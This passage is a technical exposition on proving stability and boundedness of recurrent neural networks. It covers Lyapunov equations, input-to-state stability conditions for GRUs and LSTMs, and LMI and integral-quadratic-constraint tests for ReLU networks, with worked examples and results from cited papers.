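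A different quadratic function solves the problem. Let V(x) = xᵀSx, where S satisfies the discrete Lyapunov equation

S − AᵀSA = Q

for some symmetric positive definite Q. For every such Q, the equation has a unique positive definite solution exactly when the spectral radius of A is below 1. With Q = I the solution here is the matrix with rows (4/3, 16/9) and (16/9, 356/27), and V(Ax) = V(x) − |x|² for every x. The equation is linear in the entries of S, so standard software solves it directly, without a search.

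The solution is also the sum Q + AᵀQA + (Aᵀ)²QA² + …. With Q = I, V(x) is the sum of the squared lengths of x, Ax, A²x and so on. This is the construction from the converse theorems, and for a linear system it gives a computable formula.

To include M, we measure states by √V instead of length. The largest eigenvalue of S is about 13.45, so |x|² ≥ V(x)/13.45, and the linear part multiplies √V by at most √(1 − 1/13.45) ≈ 0.962. Since √V obeys the triangle inequality,

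√V(Ax + M) ≤ 0.962 √V(x) + 3.67 m.

For m = 2, converting the resulting level back into length gives an ultimate bound of about 187, which is much too large. A constant M of length 2 can push the state out to about 16.9, and summing the norms of I, A, A², … shows that no M of that size can ultimately push it beyond 18.3. Taking S to be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 25 lowers the bound to about 38, although this S corresponds to a less obvious Q. Solving the Lyapunov equation shows whether a quadratic certificate exists, but how tight the bound is depends on the choice of Q.

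Salem's description of the network also allows eigenvalues of modulus exactly 1, which the proof excludes. The exclusion is necessary. Under x(k+1) = x(k) + tanh(x(k)), which has eigenvalue 1, a state that starts at 1 moves to 1.76, 2.70 and 3.70, and keeps growing by almost 1 at each step.

In the plain network that Salem's design was meant to improve, a saturating activation and fixed weights keep the pre-activation from exceeding ‖W‖√n + ‖B‖U + |b|. Salem also mistakenly writes that this pre-activation can grow without bound, even when the activation saturates, if the matrix of partial derivatives has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in modulus. Such an eigenvalue can make an equilibrium unstable, but it cannot make the pre-activation unbounded. With saturating activations, the added linear term is the only part of Salem's network that could make the state grow.

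### ReLU networks that fit the same argument

Salem lists ReLU among the permitted activations, but ReLU violates the assumption that M is bounded. For example, the one-neuron network x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 2 max(0, x(k)) has a stable linear part but multiplies every positive state by 2.5 at each step.

Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, found a way to keep ReLU and still have a bounded term. Their model is a piecewise-linear recurrent network that learns the behaviour of a dynamical system from measured time series. Its clipped version has the rule

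z(k+1) = A z(k) + W₁[φ(W₂ z(k) + h₂) − φ(W₂ z(k))] + h₁,

where φ is ReLU, A is diagonal, and h₁ and h₂ are constant vectors. Each of the L hidden units contributes a difference of the form max(0, s + h) − max(0, s). For h = 1 this difference is 0 when s ≤ −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at s = 0, and stays at 1 for every larger s. Neither ReLU saturates, but their difference does, and its size never exceeds |h|.

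The rest is the linear-plus-bounded argument. If ‖A‖ < 1, Hess and colleagues obtain the ultimate bound

(√L h_max ‖W₁‖ + |h₁|)/(1 − ‖A‖),

where h_max is the largest entry of h₂ in absolute value. With ‖A‖ = 0.9, 100 hidden units, h_max = 0.5, ‖W₁‖ = 2 and h₁ = 0, the bound is 100. Replacing √L h_max by the length of h₂ never makes it worse and often makes it smaller. The gap between eigenvalues and singular values does not arise here, because the norm of a diagonal matrix equals its spectral radius.

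The proof restricts A but not W₁ or W₂, so nearby trajectories can separate exponentially while staying bounded. Hess and colleagues train clipped networks on chaotic systems and on heart and brain recordings. One of their optional training penalties pushes A towards the identity matrix, which helps gradients pass through many steps but also makes 1 − ‖A‖ small and the bound large.

A bounded state does not guarantee bounded gradients either, although Salem infers one from the other. In the running example, the derivative of x(k) with respect to x(0) at the unstable equilibrium is 2.5^k, while no nearby trajectory gets beyond 4. In chaotic networks, the gradients of the training loss explode as the sequence gets longer. Hess and colleagues use clipping to bound the state and control the gradients with forcing, which at each training step moves the state part of the way towards a value inferred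 from the data.

### The GRU and the LSTM cell state

In a gated network, the factor that multiplies the old state varies with the state and the input, so there is no fixed matrix A. However, the gates are always strictly between 0 and 1, which is enough to keep the state bounded.

The GRU is the easier case. Each coordinate of its new state is a weighted average of the old coordinate and a value of tanh. If both lie between −1 and 1, so does the average. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that every trajectory enters the cube [−1, 1]^n after finitely many steps and stays there, whatever the weights, if the inputs are bounded. Their proof tracks the largest coordinate in absolute value. Let g be the value of the update gate and t the value of tanh in some coordinate j. Then

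|x_j(k+1)| − |x_j(k)| ≤ −(1 − g)(|x_j(k)| − |t|).

Outside the cube, the largest coordinate never grows, so the pre-activations stay within a fixed bound along each trajectory. This keeps g and |t| below 1 by fixed margins, so each coordinate outside [−1, 1] shrinks by at least a fixed amount per step. The cube is a trapping region for every GRU.

A state that starts outside the cube can approach it slowly. If the update gate's pre-activation can reach 6, the gate can reach 0.9975, and a coordinate's excess over 1 may shrink by only 0.25% per step. A state that starts at 100 could then take about 3,700 steps to get down to 1.01. Most users start the network at zero, which is inside the cube, so this delay does not arise.

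The LSTM's hidden state h lies between −1 and 1 because it is a gate value times a tanh value. The cell state c is different. At each step the forget gate scales the old c, and the network adds a second term without reducing the first to make room for it. Suppose the pre-activations of the forget and input gates are at most a. Both gates are then at most σ(a), and every coordinate satisfies

|c_j(k+1)| ≤ σ(a)|c_j(k)| + σ(a).

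The ultimate bound is σ(a)/(1 − σ(a)) = e^a. A finite a always exists because the gates receive only h, a bias and a bounded input. Every LSTM with bounded inputs is therefore ultimately bounded, but the bound can be large, about 403 for a = 6 and 22,026 for a = 10.

Some LSTMs do come close to it. A cell with forget, input and candidate biases of 6 and no other weights converges to about 403. In most networks the gates respond to the input, and the bound assumes that they stay almost fully open forever while tanh stays near its limit with the same sign. Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, use a slightly more careful version. Write ḡ_f, ḡ_i and ḡ_o for the largest values that the forget, input and output gates can take, and q for the largest value of the tanh term. The set where every coordinate of c has size at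 most

C = ḡ_i q/(1 − ḡ_f)

is forward-invariant. The limits come from the weights. For the forget gate, ḡ_f = σ(a_f), where a_f is the largest total that any neuron gets by adding the absolute values of its recurrent weights, its bias and its input weights times the largest input.

For short runs, counting steps gives a simpler and much tighter bound than 22,026: if c starts at zero, each step adds less than 1 to |c_j|, so |c_j| is below 1,000 after 1,000 steps. The e^a bound is also less useful for large a because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(a) rounds to exactly 1 once a exceeds about 17.3. A forget gate at that value no longer shrinks the cell state, so the proof does not apply to the actual computation.

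### Weight conditions for input-to-state stability

Control engineers who studied gated networks wanted more than boundedness. They use a network as a model of a plant, such as a chemical reactor, and let a controller choose inputs by simulating the model a few steps ahead. Nobody can measure the network's internal state, so the effect of a wrong starting state has to fade. ISS guarantees this when the input is zero. A stronger property, incremental ISS, guarantees it for every input. It requires that any two trajectories satisfy

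‖x_a(k) − x_b(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x_a(0) − x_b(0)‖, k) + γ(D),

where D is the largest difference between their inputs and β and γ are functions of the same kinds as in the definition of ISS. In their survey of learning-based control, Bonassi and colleagues note one consequence: under a constant input, all trajectories converge to a single equilibrium.

The first LSTM condition came from Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*. The network is ISS if

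(1 + ḡ_o) ḡ_f < 1 and (1 + ḡ_o) ḡ_i ‖U_c‖₁ < 1,

where U_c is the recurrent matrix inside the tanh term and ‖U_c‖₁ is its largest column sum of absolute values. This result and its successors treat the bias b_c in the same term as a second input, because otherwise the zero state would usually not be an equilibrium. The Lyapunov function is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of c and h. The new h is at most ḡ_o times the new c, so V after the step is at most 1 + ḡ_o times the size of the new c. The two conditions make both the old c and the old h shrink by a fixed factor on the way.

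The condition is strict. All the limits ḡ are at least 1/2 because they come from absolute values, so the first inequality holds only if the forget gate stays below 2/3. The cell then loses at least a third of its content at every step. A forget bias of 1, a common starting value in training, already violates the condition, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

Terzi and colleagues replaced the two inequalities with one:

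ḡ_f + ḡ_o ḡ_i ‖U_c‖ < 1.

They follow the lengths of c and h separately. Apart from input terms, the new pair of lengths is at most the old pair times the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (ḡ_f, ḡ_i‖U_c‖) and (ḡ_o ḡ_f, ḡ_o ḡ_i‖U_c‖). The second row is ḡ_o times the first, so the spectral radius is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the left side of the condition. If U_c is not zero, ḡ_f|c| + ḡ_i‖U_c‖|h| is a Lyapunov function. Apart from input terms, it shrinks at every step to at most the spectral radius times its previous value. This condition allows the forget gate to come close to 1 if U_c is small. Any single-cell network that passes the earlier test also passes this one.

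Incremental ISS demands more, because two trajectories differ in their gates as well as in their states. The steepest slope of the logistic function is 1/4, and Terzi and colleagues collect the resulting terms in

α = ¼‖U_f‖C + ḡ_i‖U_c‖ + ¼‖U_i‖q.

An LSTM is incrementally ISS if the matrix with rows (ḡ_f, α) and (ḡ_o ḡ_f, αḡ_o + ¼ tanh(C)‖U_o‖) has spectral radius below 1. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, a 2023 paper on controller design, constructs an incremental Lyapunov function, which depends on two states, for any LSTM that satisfies this condition.

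The cell-state bound C appears inside α, so a loose bound makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the pre-activation limit of the forget gate is 6 and C is 403. Then 1 − ḡ_f is about 0.0025, and ‖U_f‖ would have to be below about 0.00005 for the network to pass, even if every other recurrent matrix were zero.

For the GRU, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini found a simpler ISS condition,

‖U_c‖_∞ ḡ_r < 1,

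where ḡ_r is the largest value of the reset gate and ‖U_c‖_∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. If the state starts inside the cube, incremental ISS follows from

‖U_c‖_∞(¼‖U_r‖_∞ + ḡ_r) < 1 − ¼‖U_z‖_∞(1 + q)/(1 − ḡ_z).

For a larger set of starting states they give a stricter version, which they call potentially very conservative.

A GRU can fail the ISS condition because it is not ISS, even though its state stays bounded. One neuron with U_c = 4 and all other weights zero follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5 tanh(2x(k)). It has stable equilibria near ±0.957 and an unstable one at 0, so it is not ISS, but its state never leaves [−1, 1] once inside. A network that stores one bit in this way needs two stable states, so every ISS condition must exclude it.

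De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, returned to the LSTM and measured the state by its largest coordinate. Their condition is

ḡ_f + ḡ_i‖U_c‖_∞ < 1.

The new condition does not involve the output gate, and they expect training to be more stable because the penalty depends on fewer parameters. For a single cell, however, the new test is stricter than that of Terzi and colleagues, because the second term no longer includes the factor ḡ_o, which is always less than 1. For larger networks neither test implies the other, because either of the two matrix norms can be the larger. The factor disappears because the new test uses the infinity norm of the 2-by-2 matrix. Using the spectral radius instead would have kept ḡ_o, with ‖U_c‖_∞ in place of ‖U_c‖.

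### Tighter invariant sets

The gate limits in these LSTM conditions assume that h can be as large as 1. But once we have a bound C on the cell state, h cannot exceed ḡ_o tanh(C), which is smaller. Using this smaller limit on h lowers the gate limits, which lowers C, which lowers the limit on h again. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, prove that every round of this procedure gives a forward-invariant set inside the previous one. When they put the smaller limits into the incremental ISS condition, the spectral radius never rises from one round to the next. Every network that meets the condition in one round therefore also meets it in the next, provided the network starts inside the smaller set, as an LSTM that starts at zero always does.

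In a single LSTM cell with all four recurrent weights equal to 1, no biases and no input, the bound on |c| starts at 2.07 and tightens to 1.24, 0.90 and 0.68 over the next three rounds. The bound tends to zero, so the cell state of every trajectory does too. The cell nevertheless fails all three ISS conditions for LSTMs in their original form. The condition from Terzi and colleagues requires its left side to be below 1. For this cell the left side is 1.27 originally and 0.99 after three rounds of tightening, so the cell then meets that condition.

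Yoshihara and colleagues tested the method on 20 LSTMs with random weights. Twenty rounds of tightening reduced the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then satisfied the incremental ISS condition. Tightening had a much smaller effect on LSTMs trained to model a pair of water tanks.

### What the conditions cost in accuracy

Engineers can check these conditions after training or impose them during training, usually through a penalty on violations. Bonassi and colleagues used hard constraints in their first LSTM study. Their five-cell network modelled a simulated acid-neutralisation process with a fit of 98% after an initial transient, where 100% is a perfect match. They did not train an unconstrained network for comparison, so the result shows only that a good fit is possible under the constraints.

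They also considered using the ISS proof to bound the network's output, but warned that the bound might be too conservative. Instead they simulated 2,964 random combinations of starting state and input sequence. From these they could conclude with very high confidence that at most 1% of runs drawn from the same distribution exceed the largest output seen. The limit they found was close to that of the real process. Unlike the ISS bound, the simulated limit does not cover inputs chosen in some other way.

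Bonassi and colleagues compared two GRU networks, one trained with a penalty for violating the incremental ISS condition and one trained without it. Each had three layers of seven neurons and was trained on a simulated system of four water tanks.

| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit on test data | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Training epochs | 640 | 383 |
| Left side of the condition minus right side | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

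The penalty lowered the fit by 0.16 percentage points and lengthened training by about two thirds. The figure of 3,000 is a poor measure of the state's size, because the state stays in the cube [−1, 1]^n in both networks. Much of the figure probably comes from the factor 1/(1 − ḡ_z), which equals 1 + e^a when a is the largest pre-activation of the update gate. A limit of a = 7 and ‖U_z‖_∞ = 5.5 would be enough to produce about 3,000.

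De Carli and colleagues modelled an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles, using data from 12 experiments lasting between 2 and 7.5 hours. They report that LSTMs and GRUs trained with the ISS penalty predicted the oven's 12 temperatures better on test data than the same networks trained without it. They take this as a sign that promoting stability helps a network generalise. The evidence is weak because the test set was a single experiment. They also chose the layer sizes and learning rates to suit the penalised networks and reused them for the others, which gave the penalised networks an advantage.

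Yoshihara and colleagues use a penalty that pushes the spectral radius in the incremental ISS condition below 1 − ε. In the two-tank experiment, they measured prediction error and recovery time, the number of steps the output needs to return to normal after an input disturbance ends. As they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, recovery time tended to fall and prediction error tended to rise.

All these plants settle on their own, and the influence of their past gradually fades, so a condition that imposes the same fading on the network suits them. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini limit their conclusion to stable systems, and Yoshihara and colleagues expect larger accuracy losses on tasks that need long-term memory.

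## Certificates computed by convex optimisation

The conditions in the previous section come from worst-case limits on each gate and weight matrix. Another approach fixes only the form of the Lyapunov function, V(x) = xᵀPx, and leaves the search for the matrix P to a solver. It suits Lurye systems (also spelled Lur'e or Luré), which consist of a linear system in feedback with a simple nonlinearity. Without inputs, such a system has the form

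x(k+1) = A x(k) + B w(k), v(k) = C x(k), w(k) = φ(v(k)),

where φ acts on each coordinate of v separately. The plain RNN fits with A = 0, B = I and C = W. In Salem's network A is the fixed linear part, B = W and C = I. The running example has A = 0.5, B = 2 and C = 1.

### The linear matrix inequality

One step changes V by

(Ax + Bw)ᵀP(Ax + Bw) − xᵀPx,

a quadratic function of x and w together. If w could take any value, this could not always be negative, because at x = 0 it equals (Bw)ᵀP(Bw). The proof needs some information about φ.

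Suppose that φ(0) = 0 and that the line through any two points of φ's graph has a slope between 0 and 1. Both tanh and ReLU satisfy this. Each w_i then lies between 0 and v_i, so

w_i(v_i − w_i) ≥ 0.

An inequality of this kind, quadratic in the inputs and outputs of the activation, is a quadratic constraint. Multiply it by 2λ_i, where λ_i ≥ 0 is a number still to be chosen, and add the result for every neuron to the change in V. The total is at least as large as the change itself. If the total is negative for all x and w that are not both zero, V falls at every step. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of the λ_i, this means that the matrix with block rows

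(AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB + CᵀΛ) and (BᵀPA + ΛC, BᵀPB − 2Λ)

has to be negative definite. The unknowns P and Λ enter linearly, which makes the condition a linear matrix inequality (LMI). The set of solutions is convex, so standard solvers can search it reliably. Anyone can check the P and Λ that a solver returns by computing eigenvalues.

A certificate for the one-dimensional system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.4φ(x(k)) can be found without a solver. With P = 1 and λ = 0.5, the matrix has rows (−0.75, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.84). Its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, 0.63 − 0.49 = 0.14, is positive, so it is negative definite. Every trajectory therefore converges to zero for every φ in the class. Any λ between about 0.173 and 0.927 also works.

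If we replace 0.4 by a general gain g, the LMI has a solution exactly when −1.5 < g < 0.5. Outside that range, φ(x) = x gives x(k+1) = (0.5 + g)x(k), which does not decay. The test therefore accepts every gain that is safe for the whole class in this simple case, but it can reject safe gains in larger systems.

### From convergence to a bound

The LMI proves that every trajectory converges to the origin, which is more than boundedness, so it must reject the running example, where g = 2. But we can prove that system bounded with a different quadratic constraint, w² ≤ 1. Ask for numbers ρ < 1 and τ ≥ 0 such that

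(0.5x + 2w)² ≤ ρx² + τw²

for all x and w. With ρ = 0.5 and τ = 8, the matrix of the difference has rows (−0.25, 1) and (1, −4). It is negative semidefinite, which recovers the ultimate bound of 4 found earlier by hand with V = x². For n saturating neurons the constraint becomes |w|² ≤ n, and the inequality is again an LMI once ρ is fixed. ReLU has no such limit on its output, so a quadratic proof for ReLU networks has to use the slope.

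A network with a bias or an input usually does not settle at the origin, but a P found without them still gives an ultimate bound. Because the LMI is strict, V(f(x)) ≤ ρV(x) for some ρ < 1 when the input and bias are zero. Switching them on moves the next state by at most some distance s, since φ changes no faster than its argument. Measuring states by √V, as for Salem's network, gives

√V(x(k+1)) ≤ √ρ √V(x(k)) + √p s,

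where p is the largest eigenvalue of P. The ultimate level of √V is √p s/(1 − √ρ).

For x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.4φ(x(k) + b) + u(k), λ = 0.36 gives the best possible rate, ρ = 0.81. Then |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.9|x(k)| + 0.4|b| + |u(k)|, and if |u(k)| ≤ U for all k, the ultimate bound on |x(k)| is 4|b| + 10U. The term 4|b| cannot be made smaller in general, because with ReLU, b = 1 and no input, the system has an equilibrium at 4.

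### Why a one-step constraint is conservative

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, took a test case from the control literature to compare different constraints. Its linear part has the transfer function

G(z) = (2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z),

which is shorthand for a linear recurrence. Closing the loop through φ, with a minus sign and an adjustable gain α ≥ 0, gives

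v(k+1) = 0.5v(k) − α[2φ(v(k)) + 0.92φ(v(k−1))].

The stability margin is the largest α at which a test still certifies stability. If φ(v) = v, the loop becomes unstable at α = 1/0.92 ≈ 1.087, so no test that covers every φ with slopes between 0 and 1 can have a larger margin. The LMI above, which engineers call the circle criterion in this setting, has a margin of 0.651.

The gap arises because w(v − w) ≥ 0 constrains each step separately. The test must therefore also cover an activation that passes its input unchanged at even steps and blocks it at odd ones. With α = 0.7, a starting value of v = 1 and nothing stored from earlier steps, the values of v are 1, −0.9, −1.094, 0.985 and 1.197, and they keep growing in magnitude. Every two steps multiply v by 0.25 − 1.92α, whose magnitude passes 1 at α = 0.651, the same value at which the test stops working.

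No fixed φ in the class can behave like this, because it would have to map −0.9 to 0 and −1.094 to −1.094, which requires a slope of more than 5 between the two points. To exclude such sequences, we need constraints that compare values of the activation at different times.

### Constraints that link different times

For any two points (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂) on the graph of φ, the slope condition gives

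(w₂ − w₁)[(v₂ − v₁) − (w₂ − w₁)] ≥ 0.

The two points can come from two neurons with the same activation or from one neuron at two different times. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use the second possibility by treating N consecutive steps as one large step, which they call lifting. A neuron's N activations can then be treated as N neurons, and a static constraint can link any two of them. The resulting V has to fall only from one block of N steps to the next, so it is a finite-step Lyapunov function.

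Lifting does not link one block to the next, so with N = 2 the growing sequence above still satisfies every constraint. The first block leaves 1 unchanged and sets −0.9 to 0, as ReLU would. The next leaves −1.094 unchanged and sets 0.985 to 0, as ReLU's mirror image −max(0, −v) would. Because each block is consistent on its own, the constraints allow this sequence, and the margin for N = 2 cannot exceed 0.651.

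Zames–Falb multipliers, named after George Zames and Peter Falb, link values across the whole trajectory. The simplest case is

Σ w(k)[e(k) − e(k−1)] ≥ 0, where e(k) = v(k) − w(k),

with the sum running from step 0 to any later step and e(−1) = 0. It holds because both w and v − w are non-decreasing functions of v. That makes w(k) the slope of some convex function F at the point e(k), with F(0) = 0 and F never negative. By convexity, each term is at least F(e(k)) − F(e(k−1)). These differences telescope, leaving F at the last point, which is not negative. The alternating activation violates this inequality as soon as it passes −1.094, when the sum drops to about −0.98.

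The general version uses weights m_i for time shifts i from −N to N. Every weight except m_0 must be zero or negative, and the sum of all the weights must not be negative. Solvers can search for the weights and P together because both enter the LMI linearly.

A single term of such a sum can be negative. For φ(v) = 0.5v, the sequence v = 2, 1 gives terms of 1 and −0.25. Inequalities that hold for running totals are called integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), because the continuous-time version contains an integral. An IQC is "hard" if it holds at every finite time and "dynamic" if it involves stored past values.

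To use one, we extend the state x to a longer vector x̂ that also contains recent values of v and w, up to a horizon N, and let V be quadratic in x̂. Write q(k) for the term of the IQC at step k. A strict LMI gives

V(x̂(k+1)) − V(x̂(k)) + ε|x̂(k)|² + q(k) ≤ 0

for some ε > 0. V may rise at a step where q(k) is negative. But adding up all the steps removes the q terms, because their running total is never negative, and leaves ε Σ|x̂(k)|² ≤ V(x̂(0)). The squares have a finite sum, so the state tends to zero.

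The same inequality also gives a bound when there are inputs. If the stored values start at zero, Σ|x(k)|² is at most a constant C times |x(0)|². The sum of all future squared lengths, which is the Lyapunov function from the converse theorems, therefore shrinks by at least a fraction 1/C at every step. So trajectories decay exponentially, and after some fixed number of steps M₀ every state has at most half its original length. Bounded inputs and biases can add only a bounded amount over M₀ steps, so the finite-step argument gives an ultimate bound.

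### Constraints that only ReLU satisfies

ReLU has properties that most functions with slopes between 0 and 1 lack. Its output is never negative, it is never below its input, and it always equals either 0 or the input:

w ≥ 0, w − v ≥ 0, w(w − v) = 0.

The first two are linear, and an LMI needs quadratic expressions, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues multiply them in pairs. For any two points i and j on the graph,

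w_i w_j ≥ 0, (w_i − v_i)(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0 and w_i(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0.

The equality is useful too, because its multiplier may have either sign. The paper also examines a fourth property, that scaling the input by a positive number scales the output equally, and finds that it adds nothing to the full set.

For one neuron at one time, the products are either zero or squares, which are non-negative for every activation, so the ReLU constraints only help when they link several neurons or several times. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dynamic version for a single ReLU that links every step to the N before it, and proves that the resulting set contains all Zames–Falb constraints with the same horizon. Each product is also individually non-negative, so for ReLU the extended V falls at every step,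 not just overall.

They then returned to the loop with G(z) and found these margins:

| Constraints used by the test | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |
| ReLU, static with lifting | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| Any slope from 0 to 1, dynamic | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Any slope from 0 to 1, static with lifting | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |

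The small differences at N = 1 are about as large as the tolerance of the search for α. Longer horizons also improve the static ReLU test, which reached 4.3 at N = 5, 33.5 at N = 8 and 181.5 at N = 12 in the 2024 experiments. The general tests cannot certify a margin above 1.087, because φ(v) = v destabilises the loop there. Their best value in the table is 0.911, but Vahedi Noori and colleagues report that an earlier study reached the 1.087 limit using the Zames–Falb method with other filters.

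ReLU does so much better because it outputs 0 when v is negative, so the feedback never pushes v upwards. If v(k) is positive, the feedback pulls the next value down to at most half of v(k), and often below zero. Once v is negative, the feedback still active from the previous step can only push it further down, and after that v halves at every step. With φ(v) = v, the feedback would push a negative v upwards, and at high gain each overshoot would be larger than the last.

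This argument works for every α ≥ 0, so the ReLU loop's stability margin is infinite. The certified 221 is therefore conservative, though far better than 0.911. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also simulated the loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, and every trajectory converged. Trajectories can grow large before they converge. From v = 1, the state goes to −199.5 and −191.75 before it starts halving.

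The large margin holds only for exact ReLU. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with 0. With a slope of 0.1 and α = 100, a loop that starts at v = −1 moves to 19.5, then to about −3,881, and diverges. Someone who replaces the activation after certifying the network therefore has to run the test again.

These results come from one example, a loop with one neuron and two state variables, in which the sign of the feedback happens to suit ReLU. The advantage was smaller in another example from the 2024 experiments, with two neurons and four state variables. In that example the gain was bounded. The gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size, where the size of a sequence is the square root of its summed squares. One-step constraints gave bounds of 7.6 for ReLU and 34.4 for the general class, and lifting over six steps lowered them to 3.1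 and 4.3.

### Networks with several ReLU neurons

In March 2026 the same group extended the dynamic constraints to any number of neurons. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, link every pair of neurons at every pair of times within the horizon. They also prove that a longer horizon can never worsen the best bound, because any solution for horizon N becomes a solution for N + 1 after padding its matrices with zeros. Their example has two ReLU neurons and two inputs, and its output is the activation of the first neuron. N = 0 is the one-step test, and smaller bounds on the gain are better:

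| Constraints used by the test | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, static with lifting | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Any slope from 0 to 1, dynamic | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Any slope from 0 to 1, static with lifting | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The true gain is at least 1, since a single positive pulse on the first input appears unchanged at the output, so the bound of 1.136 is at most 14% too high. Most of the improvement here comes from linking different times. Even at N = 1, the dynamic test for the general class gives a tighter bound than the static ReLU test at N = 3.

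A bound on this gain does not by itself bound the state under a nonzero constant input, because the squares of such an input have an infinite sum. But the LMI used to establish the gain bound also proves that the state converges to zero without input, and the earlier argument then gives an ultimate bound.

Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) combined ReLU's sign properties with static Zames–Falb constraints in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*. A matrix M is copositive if xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries, a weaker requirement than positive semidefiniteness. For a ReLU with input v and output w, neither w nor w − v has negative entries, so every copositive matrix yields a valid constraint on ReLU.

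The test with copositive constraints was tried on a network of six neurons, with one weight varied by up to 2 and another by up to 10 in either direction. It certified every combination of weights that the same test certified without those constraints, and some more. A test using sign information without the older constraints did worse than those constraints over most of the range, but it certified at least one combination that they missed.

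Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, found every quadratic constraint that holds for a layer of n ReLU neurons at a single time step. A constraint is valid exactly when it satisfies 2^n copositivity conditions, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Only ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−v), satisfy every valid constraint. Quadratic constraints cannot distinguish the two because a quadratic expression keeps its value when the input v and output w both change sign.

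In an example with a four-dimensional ReLU, the earlier constraints certified stability for feedback gains up to 0.699, and the complete set certified it for gains up to about 1.10. The stability test is still not exact with the complete set, because V is limited to quadratic functions.

### Incremental stability with a structured P

A quadratic function can also measure the distance between two trajectories. D’Amico, La Bella and Farina, in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a class of recurrent neural networks*, use this for systems of the form x(k+1) = f(Ax(k) + Bu(k)). Each coordinate of f is either the identity or a nonlinear function with a Lipschitz constant L_i, meaning that its output never changes by more than L_i times the change in its argument. Let Ã be the matrix A with row i multiplied by L_i, or by 1 for the identity. The system is incrementally ISS if

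ÃᵀPÃ − P is negative definite

for some positive definite P with a particular structure. In every row and column that belongs to a nonlinear coordinate, all off-diagonal entries of P must be zero. The proof replaces each nonlinear function by its steepest allowed slope, one coordinate at a time. An off-diagonal entry would multiply differences from two coordinates, and their product can have either sign.

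For a plain tanh network, A = W and P is diagonal. The matrix W with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), analysed in the last section using the discrete Lyapunov equation, has an operator norm of about 2.12, so the simple condition ‖W‖ < 1 fails. With P = diag(1, 8), the matrix WᵀPW − P has rows (−0.75, 1) and (1, −2) and is negative definite, so any two trajectories of this network under the same input converge to each other.

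D'Amico, La Bella and Farina prove that their condition is less conservative than several earlier ones, including a condition on products of weight norms for one-layer autoregressive networks. For echo state networks (RNNs with fixed random recurrent weights) whose Lipschitz constants are all 1, their condition is equivalent to an earlier one that rescales the neurons before taking the norm.

Requiring P to be diagonal also excludes some matrices with small eigenvalues. Geiselhart and Wirth's matrix with rows (1.5, 1) and (−2, −1) has a spectral radius of 0.71, but no diagonal P works for it. No test that uses only Lipschitz constants could accept this matrix, because the identity and the zero function satisfy the same Lipschitz bound as tanh. With the identity in the first coordinate and the zero function in the second, x₁ grows by half at every step.

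### Gated networks in Lurye form

The GRU multiplies vectors that both depend on the state, which a Lurye system does not allow. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, rewrote the GRU as a linear system in feedback with activations and products, and tried to apply a less conservative test. The test uses a Lurye-Postnikov Lyapunov function, which adds integrals of the activation functions to a quadratic term. The integral from 0 to v is well defined for a scalar activation, but a product of a gate and a signal depends on several variables, and its integral usually depends on the path taken through them, so it does not define a function of the state.

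This rules out one construction, but not the existence of a Lyapunov function, because every GRU has the cube [−1, 1]^n as a trapping region. Simpler quadratic constraints also still hold. Since a gate lies between 0 and 1, the product w of a gate and a signal v satisfies w(v − w) ≥ 0. However, this constraint allows the gate to take any value in that range at any step, and the same kind of worst-case assumption makes the hand-derived conditions conservative.

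Hilgert and Schwung changed the network instead. They replaced the update gate with a trained constant and made the reset gate an added input to the tanh term rather than a factor in it. The modified network fits the Lurye form and the LMI test. They report accuracy similar to that of the GRU and LSTM in predicting the remaining life of jet engines from NASA data. In a second study, they used the network to estimate an unmeasured output of a simulated boiler and tested the whole loop of boiler, controller and network with a single LMI.

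With this change, the input can no longer determine how long the network keeps its old state. Boundedness alone required neither the change nor an LMI, because the modified network still uses the weighted average that confines the GRU's state to its cube.

### How the problem grows with the network

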